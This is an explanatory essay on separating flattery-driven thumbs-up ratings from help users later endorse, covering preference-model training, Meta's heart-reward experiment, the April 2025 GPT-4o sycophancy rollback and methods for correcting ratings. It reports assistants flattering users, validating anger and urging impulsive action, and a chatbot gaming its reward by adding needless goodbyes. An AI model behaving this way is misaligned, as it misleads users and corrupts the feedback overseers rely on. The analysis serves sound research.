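# Telling flattery-driven approval from help that users later endorse, in feedback on AI assistants

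## What a thumbs-up measures and what it leaves out

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers side by side for the user to pick the better one. These clicks are **immediate ratings**, which users give during the conversation or just after it. Companies value them because they cost little and come from people with real questions, and use them to compare versions of an assistant and sometimes to train the next one.

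A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not why. The user may have found the advice useful, or may simply have enjoyed hearing that the plan was excellent and the other person was in the wrong. **Sycophancy** is agreement with the user, or praise of the user, that the facts or the merits do not justify. **Flattery-driven approval** is a favourable rating given because the answer agreed with or praised the user, and not because it helped. The same user may judge the answer differently a month later. **Later endorsement** is the user's own judgement, after time has passed or the results are known, that the answer helped. The practical problem is to work out how many of the answers that received a thumbs-up would also receive later endorsement.

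### How a click changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. The developer starts with a model that can already produce fluent text and trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this with many thousands of prompts. A **reward signal** is a number that a response receives in this process. Developers usually combine several weighted signals, such as one for correctness, one for safety, and one for whether users like the response.

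People can't score every response by hand, so developers train a second model to do it. This **preference model** learns from a limited number of human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, it gives each answer a score *r* and estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Developers then use the score as a reward signal to train the assistant. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, agreement raises *r*, and training makes the assistant agree more often.

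Live users' clicks can enter the same loop directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who leave no heart have expressed no opinion. Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, and the one that scored best was used to update it.

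Companies also use immediate ratings later, in A/B tests that randomly assign live users to different versions and compare the results. OpenAI compares versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta counted hearts, over at least a million prompts for each version. Giving hearts a lighter weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%, from 1 heart per thousand prompts to 1.28. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily trained version also added needless goodbyes, with the share of answers containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so the reward for hearts had in part become a reward for ending conversations.

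An A/B test of user approval is a poor check on a model trained on thumbs ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, a model that learned to flatter will also do well in the test, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. Developers can avoid this problem by using thumbs clicks only to find conversations, then judging the answers by other means. On Claude, clicking either button shares the conversation with Anthropic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched these shared conversations for sycophantic answers and tested newer models on them.

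### Warmth, agreement and sycophancy

The cheerful tone of Meta's retrained chatbot was not in itself sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as how much a model's output leads users to infer good intent, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. A warm answer in this sense can still express disagreement. For example, it can express sympathy over a bad week at work and then call the user's angry email to their manager a mistake.

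In practice, warmth and unjustified agreement are hard to separate. Ibrahim and her co-authors trained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same, and tested them on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Training three of the models in a cold, neutral style did not cause a comparable rise. A developer who rewards warmth may therefore also get unjustified agreement.

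Agreement seems to matter more to users than tone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people read or take part in conversations about personal conflicts in which the assistant either affirmed the user's conduct or did not. Participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality. The experiment also varied the assistant's style. A neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the assistant's influence on users, according to *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, The Decoder's news report on the version published in *Science*. A filter that removed compliments and exclamation marks would therefore leave this kind of sycophancy in place.

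Agreement is appropriate when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the context does not warrant it, and they used that definition to re-examine three public datasets of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of about 11 points. The margin was about 9 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on an open website, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries. The margin was often largest where the user's claim was valid. Much of the approval for agreeable answers is thus approval of correct answers, which a method that penalised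 all agreement would discard.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented and aren't estimates for any real assistant. Suppose 2,000 people each ask an assistant whether their first novel is ready to send to literary agents. A randomly chosen half get a candid answer that names the weak chapters, and the other half get a flattering one. Everyone rates the answer immediately, and three months later a researcher asks them whether it helped.

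| Invented figures | Candid answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up now, endorsement later | 520 | 400 |
| Thumbs-up now, no endorsement later | 180 | 400 |
| No thumbs-up now, endorsement later | 130 | 50 |
| Neither | 170 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Flattering answers get a thumbs-up more often, 80% to 70%, but users later endorse them less often, 45% to 65%. Suppose the assistant now gives each kind of answer half the time, and training on thumbs makes it give flattering answers every time. Approval rises from 75% to 80%, which the company will see as an improvement, while later endorsement falls from 55% to 45%. Collecting more clicks would not help, because two million users with the same habits would produce the same percentages, only more precisely.

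Of the 400 flattering answers that users approved at first but did not endorse later, 220 can be attributed to flattery. That is the excess over the 180 candid answers that followed the same pattern, because some sound advice disappoints and some people's circumstances change. The comparison works because users received flattering or candid answers at random. The top row may also include flattery-driven approval, from users who liked the praise, never learned that it was undeserved, and still speak well of it in the spring.

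A thumbs-up also means different things in the two columns. Users later endorsed 74% of the candid answers they had given a thumbs-up (520 of 700) and 50% of the flattering ones (400 of 800). This matters to a company that wants to avoid following up with every user. The answer to the researcher's question after three months is a **long-term label**, a measurement taken after the conversation that a developer can use to evaluate or train an assistant. Regret scores and outcomes are other examples. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect. A **behaviour-based surrogate** is a score that stands in for them, which the company computes from what users do, such as rating an answer, coming back or rephrasing a question.

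Say the company follows up all 2,000 users once, without recording which answers were flattering, and finds that users later endorsed 61% of the answers they had given a thumbs-up and 36% of the rest. It then uses those two rates to predict endorsement from thumbs alone, which gives 54% for candid answers and 56% for flattering ones. The true figures are 65% and 45%, so the surrogate puts the two kinds of answer in the wrong order even though the company fitted it to real long-term labels.

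### When a user can judge at once

Advice has most of its effect after the conversation, so a person who rates it immediately has to guess at that effect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer influences this guess, since a rosy answer raises the user's expectations and therefore the rating. The paper proposes a **hindsight rating**, given after the person sees the real or simulated result of acting on the advice. In one experiment, 200 people shopped for products with the help of a chatbot and could not see the features they had asked about. The researchers had trained one chatbot on the immediate ratings of simulated customers and another on simulated hindsight. Participants' immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the rating was 2.65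 for the first and 3.71 for the second.

One of the hidden features, whether a television had 8K resolution, was a plain fact. How reliable an immediate rating is therefore depends on whether the user can check the answer before clicking, not just on the subject of the question. A programmer who runs the code sees the result within seconds, and praise will not make a crash look like success. Users can also look up a date, or check a summary against a document they have open. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for assistants that serve long-term well-being, accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarisation, coding and retrieval. They object to its use where people bring their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals.

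The gap between a user's immediate approval and later judgement is likely to be large for personal decisions. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner, change career or put off seeing a doctor will learn the result in months or years, if at all, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. Cheng and colleagues add that personal questions have no agreed right answer to compare a response with, which makes sycophancy hard to recognise in any single reply. The gap is also likely to be large when people ask about the merit of their own ideas. The author of a business plan or a poem is the person least able to notice that the praise is too high, and has the most reason to enjoy it. The gap can also vary within a subject. A user can tell at once whether a program runs, but may take a year to find out whether its design was a good idea.

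Questions of this sort are a substantial minority of what people ask. Anthropic examined about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on what to do in the user's own life. Three-quarters of those were about health, careers, relationships or money. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, checked such things as whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures describe what the assistant did, and we can't tell from them which users would endorse the advice now, because the transcripts end before anyone had acted on it.

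### Later, and on reflection

Asking people again later gives them more time to think, but does not itself tell them anything new. **Endorsement on reflection** is the judgement that the user would reach if well informed and thinking carefully, whether or not they ever do so. One of the invented novelists may hear nothing from any agent for three months, never find out why, and still be grateful for the assistant's praise. This is later endorsement with little reflection behind it. Another may get an editor's report the same afternoon, compare it with the assistant's answer and change her mind within hours. Researchers can record later endorsement by asking users for it, but they can only estimate endorsement on reflection, because it is an ideal that nobody observes directly.

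There are five main views on how to tell flattery-driven approval from help that users later endorse. They differ on whether people notice that flattery misled them, and whether a person's later judgment should count for more than their first.

1. Immediate ratings can remain the basis of training, provided the developer finds the part that flattery contributes and corrects for it.
2. The developer should put the question to users again, days or weeks afterwards, and learn from the second answer.
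3. Advice should stand or fall by what happened when somebody acted on it.
4. What people do over weeks and months shows what they endorse, and a company can infer it without asking them.
5. The developer should state in advance what a good answer is and judge answers by that standard, whether or not users approve.

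## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI revised it several times in that period. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in the pre-launch test liked the updated model, but OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after starting the release because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's two posts and later newspaper reporting describe the decision in detail, but they don't establish how much of the flattery came from these ratings.

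### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Their New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and includes much that the company left out.

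Silly compliments were the most visible problem, but a more serious one, which OpenAI acknowledged, was that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This was quick because it needed no new training. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and the longer account on Friday 2 May.

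The version OpenAI restored after the April update was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the previous version, from late March, GG. Altman complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still went back to GG because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

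### The added reward signal

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI's engineers had tested separately and found beneficial. They involved user feedback (including the thumbs signal), ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data, among other things. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal carried.

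A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose a candid answer scores half a point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but a full point lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and training favours candour. Now suppose two changes each move ten percentage points of weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal. Either change alone cuts the lead to 0.05, so the candid answer stays ahead. Both together give 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so training now favours flattery, a reversal that testing each change separately would not have revealed.

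Some of the update's changes did not involve reweighting reward signals, and OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data would have weakened the primary signal. It said only that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect from memory.

The programmer Simon Willison, who commented on OpenAI's account the day it appeared, was surprised that the company had apparently not used thumbs data in this way before, since it had collected the clicks for a couple of years. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on other user choices. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) cites people who had worked on the model as saying that it was trained on side-by-side choices, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Staff called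 the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. OpenAI therefore kept using the method for later updates, although some employees had warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe.

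Because GG was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the thumbs signal, it is harder to treat that signal as the single cause. But GG had itself been trained on user choices, so its sycophancy may have had a similar source.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI tests new versions in several ways. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts, without live users, to measure qualities such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results on these looked good, including on the ones that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious use and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so a model that praised a bad business plan would pass them.

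No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet become a condition for release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test with a small number of live users was favourable. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. Four employees told the Times that one of these, HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, which many companies treat as a sign of satisfaction.

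In the remaining, less formal check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to each new model at length to catch faults that don't show up in the numbers. According to OpenAI, some of these testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The Times's account suggests a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results.

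OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good scores and a successful user test against the impressions of some experienced colleagues who had tested the model. The company explained that they launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried it. They also expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it in advance. OpenAI later said that launching was the wrong call and that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

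Commercial pressure may have made the numbers more persuasive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. Managers also displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and praised it at staff meetings, the Journal reported. This doesn't prove that anyone knowingly accepted more flattery in exchange for growth. A manager who cared only about helping users could have made the same mistake by assuming that people who like an answer and come back the next day have been well served.

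### How much blame the thumbs deserve

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment", saying that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. Engineers usually identify which change caused a problem through an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named, from none to all, would require eight versions of the model. It would show whether the thumbs signal produced sycophancy by itself, only in combination with other changes, or hardly at all. OpenAI did not publish an ablation with its account.

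Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the components of HH and traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the published account and may reflect internal experiments, but the article describes none, and an outsider cannot tell how the teams ruled out the other changes. It is reasonable to believe that the thumbs ratings contributed, particularly since other researchers have found in controlled experiments that raters favour agreement. The size of the contribution is unknown.

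The case is stronger evidence about testing than about training. Users preferred HH in side-by-side comparisons and were more likely to return to it, but within days OpenAI judged its behaviour unacceptable. The favourable A/B test did not reveal the model's sycophancy, whatever its cause.

The episode does not show that users who liked a flattering answer changed their minds about it. OpenAI's two posts contain no thumbs figures from before or after the launch, and the people who complained on X and Reddit were not necessarily those who had approved of HH in the test. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, offered an explanation that would allow them to be the same people. Fortune quoted her as saying that more flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side", but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. She compared it to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after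 successful taste tests. The company soon had to bring back the original. Her guess fits the facts, but it is also possible that most users went on enjoying HH while a vocal minority objected, or that people disliked the public spectacle more than the answers they were getting themselves. OpenAI would have had to follow the same users over time to choose between these explanations.

### The promise to weigh long-term satisfaction

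In its short post of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and was revising its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure this. Its fuller account of 2 May listed six improvements, none of them about long-term satisfaction. They included a test phase for volunteers and a commitment to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good. OpenAI also said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

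OpenAI returned to the idea three months later in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term", not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. It said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, a measure on which HH had done well. It named no survey, follow-up interval or regret score, so readers cannot tell whether the new measurement involved asking users anything.

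Reporting from later that year describes pressure in the other direction. In October 2025, Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wrote that the company should, for example, be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, which also rely on immediate ratings. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced such feedback with expert review and extensive testing. This limits the influence of immediate ratings but does not by itself give weight to later ones.

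OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026) argues that the value of AI lies in "work accomplished" and not in the number of people who use it, but the post addresses finance chiefs who want to know what they get for their spending. In these statements, OpenAI did not name the long-term measure it had promised, report a result from it or say how much it counts in training.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

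On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Others had lost a tool they relied on for work. By Sunday 10 August, Altman had said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, and paying subscribers regained access.

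Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-4o with its replacement, GPT-5, and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users, however, found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend.

GPT-4o remained available for another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that protesters' feedback about warmth and creative work had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, saying they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement.

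The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only users who paid at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new chat. That share may still have amounted to about 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026), or several hundred thousand, according to the Journal.

Two studies of posts under the hashtag #keep4o give a better idea of what the protesters valued. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from only 381 accounts, written over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. Lai argues that the forced removal turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data can show only that the two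 kinds of complaint occurred together.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with a language model. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count under two headings. Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Personal support with things like work, study and decisions, or a shared history of working together, appeared in 11%.

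These posts are at least later judgements. People wrote them after months of use, when the momentary pleasure of a reply would have long faded, and many believed that GPT-4o had done them lasting good. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Dismissing all approval of GPT-4o as the effect of flattery would mean dismissing his account too.

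But the protesters were defending a whole model, while the later endorsement that matters for training is of particular answers. Someone can miss GPT-4o's warmth, resent losing it without warning and still think that its advice about their job was poor. We can't tell from the posts which answers the protesters would approve again. The posts also concern GPT-4o as it was after the rollback, so they are not evidence that anyone missed HH, which most users had for only a few days. It is also hard for outsiders to check how sycophantic the post-rollback version was. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still reach GPT-4o after February. According to Wu, however, OpenAI withdrew the continually updated ChatGPT version from developers four days after the retirement, and the newest fixed version still available is from November 2024.

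The hashtag also attracted people who wanted the model kept, and those with regrets had little reason to use it. By then the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and it said that most involved GPT-4o. OpenAI disputes how far the chatbot caused such illnesses. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". We can't tell from the petitions or the support group's files how common each experience was, because the people in both had come forward themselves.

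## The view that immediate ratings can be corrected

The person who asked a question is well placed to rate the answer because they know what they wanted. For some tasks, such as coding, they can also check the answer before rating it. These ratings are unpaid, and no survey can collect as many. People who hold this view accept that flattery inflates some ratings, but they treat it as a measurement error that developers can work out and subtract, just as a shopkeeper whose scale reads 50 grams too heavy can subtract 50 grams from every reading.

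### How much flattery adds

An early estimate came from researchers at Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting one of two choices:

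P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates α, the weight of each feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with a difference in scores.

Other things being equal, a single feature changed the probability that people chose an answer by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. The 23 features together predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data, so the list probably left out little that such a model could detect. In a preference model, a 56% chance corresponds to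 a score lead of about a quarter of a point, which is small in one comparison, but training applies it thousands of times in the same direction.

Personal advice rarely contains a belief that can be marked true or false, so in *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at how answers protect a person's "face", Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to keep up in company. They applied their test, ELEPHANT, which covers several ways of protecting face too much, to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept a doubtful premise or to suggest ways of coping with a problem instead of changing it. So the choices favoured a soothing manner more clearly than bad advice. Cheng's group later found differences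 across four datasets, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as significant but small.

Experiments on personal conflicts give more direct evidence of how affirmation affects ratings. The version of the affirmation study published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in a dilemma where a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. After sycophantic answers, they were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the two imagined-dilemma experiments and by 10% in the real conflicts.

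The study compared answers that endorsed the user's conduct with answers that disapproved of it. It had no neutral condition, and the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as affirming. The 9% to 15% is therefore the difference between two opposite verdicts, and the difference between a flattering answer and a balanced one might be smaller.

The size of the effect also depends on who is rating and what the user has claimed. Bhattacharjee's team broke down the agreement margins reported earlier by type of claim, in percentage points:

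| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred correction in such cases. When the stakes were high, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore can't apply one dataset's flattery correction to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by type of claim and then reweighting it, so that the data does not favour agreement mainly where the user needed correcting.

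Some sycophancy comes from sources other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the models had trained on examples of good answers, but before they trained on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most after preference training, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

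These results mean that ratings are less to blame for sycophancy, but also that a developer could remove all the flattery from its ratings and still release a sycophantic model. The results may not hold for larger models. Many of the example answers also came from bigger models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have had an earlier influence. And the study examines training on fixed sets of preferences, not repeated training on users' reactions to a model's latest answers.

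### Paired answers

To measure the effect of praise, a developer can take a sound answer and write a second version that adds praise but keeps every fact, warning and recommendation. Someone else checks that the substance is the same. The developer then shows each version to a random half of the users who ask that kind of question. Any difference in the thumbs-up rate beyond chance is due to the praise. The developer can also add such pairs to the preference model's training data as ties, which trains the model not to score an answer higher for containing praise.

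Cheng and colleagues did something close to this in one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, varying the answer's style separately from its verdict with 804 people. An endorsing verdict raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, while style had no significant effect. A developer who tested only changes of tone might conclude that flattery was not distorting the ratings, even though endorsement was distorting them a good deal.

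Agreement is harder to isolate because it is often the substance of the answer. If someone asks whether they were right to skip their sister's wedding, "yes" is the advice, and removing it would change the content. The developer can instead keep the case the same and change the user. Sharma's team tested assistants this way. They asked for comments on the same argument, poem or mathematical solution, sometimes adding that the user liked it or had written it, and sometimes that the user disliked it or had not written it. The comments were more positive in the first case and more negative in the second.

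*ELEPHANT*, the 2026 conference version of Cheng's work on face, applies the same idea to personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 models moral conflicts, each told from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A developer could collect ratings from both sides in the same way. If both people give a thumbs-up to being told they did nothing wrong, at least one rating rewards an answer the model should not have given.

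### Subtracting the flattery term

Once a developer can identify flattering answers, it can fit a simple model:

rating = a + b × usefulness + c × flattery

Here, a is a baseline, b is how much ratings rise with usefulness, and c is how much they rise with flattery when usefulness stays the same. The corrected rating is the original rating minus c × flattery.

In the example of the invented novelists, candid answers received a thumbs-up from 70% of users and later endorsement from 65%, while flattering answers received 80% and 45%. Suppose the developer measures usefulness by later endorsement, with 1 for users who endorsed the answer and 0 for the rest. An ordinary least-squares fit to all 2,000 users gives a = 56%, b = 22 percentage points and c = 14 percentage points. Subtracting 14 points from the flattering answers' approval lowers it from 80% to 66%, below the 70% for candid answers,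 which puts the two kinds of answer in the right order.

In the first version of the example, the company drew the wrong conclusion from the same follow-up survey because it had not recorded which answers were flattering. Once it records this, it can use 2,000 follow-ups to help correct millions of clicks instead of following up with everyone, as long as later users respond to flattery the same way.

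The result depends on measuring usefulness. Without that measure, the developer would see only that flattering answers were rated ten points higher and would subtract ten points, leaving the two kinds tied at 70%. Ten points is too little because the flattering answers were also less useful, which had already lowered their ratings. A developer who ignores usefulness can also subtract too much. Where agreeable answers are more often correct, as with many factual claims, the developer will attribute to flattery some of the approval those answers earned by being right.

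The measure of usefulness also can't come from the ratings themselves. If the developer uses thumbs-ups, or a preference model that predicts them, the regression can attribute the whole ten-point advantage to usefulness and set c to zero, which leaves nothing to subtract. Sharma and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having GPT-4 label answers for truthfulness and other qualities without seeing which one people had chosen. But the text alone doesn't show whether the advice worked. For personal questions, the measure has to come from users' later answers, from outcomes or from a separate standard of quality, and each of those is the basis of a rival view. Correcting immediate ratings can help a developer get more out of a limited amount of such evidence, but can't replace it.

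### Deserved praise

The flattery term must leave out deserved praise, or it will penalize an assistant for telling a good writer that her book is good. The automatic grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues first classifies each of the user's claims as, for example, valid, contested, unsupported or unverifiable. It then places the assistant's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and marks the response as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

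That is good agreement, but three of the paper's own authors supplied the labels, after discussing the cases on which they disagreed. A grader also has less evidence for checking a user's claim that his mother is controlling than for checking a date he gets wrong. It has only his account of her, and if that account is unfair, an answer that looks like deserved sympathy may be flattery.

Asking models to be more critical, regardless of merit, can reduce undeserved approval but increase undeserved blame. *Social Sycophancy* describes a test of eight models on 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's most popular reply had blamed the person in half of the posts and cleared them in the other half. The models had to give a one-word verdict. The researchers then added a sentence asking for direct advice,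 even if critical. On average, the share of blameworthy people whom the models cleared fell from 44% to 27%, but the share of blameless people whom they blamed rose from 25% to 42%. Overall accuracy fell from 66% to 65%. These averages include Claude and Gemini at their original scores, because none of the methods the researchers tried had improved them.

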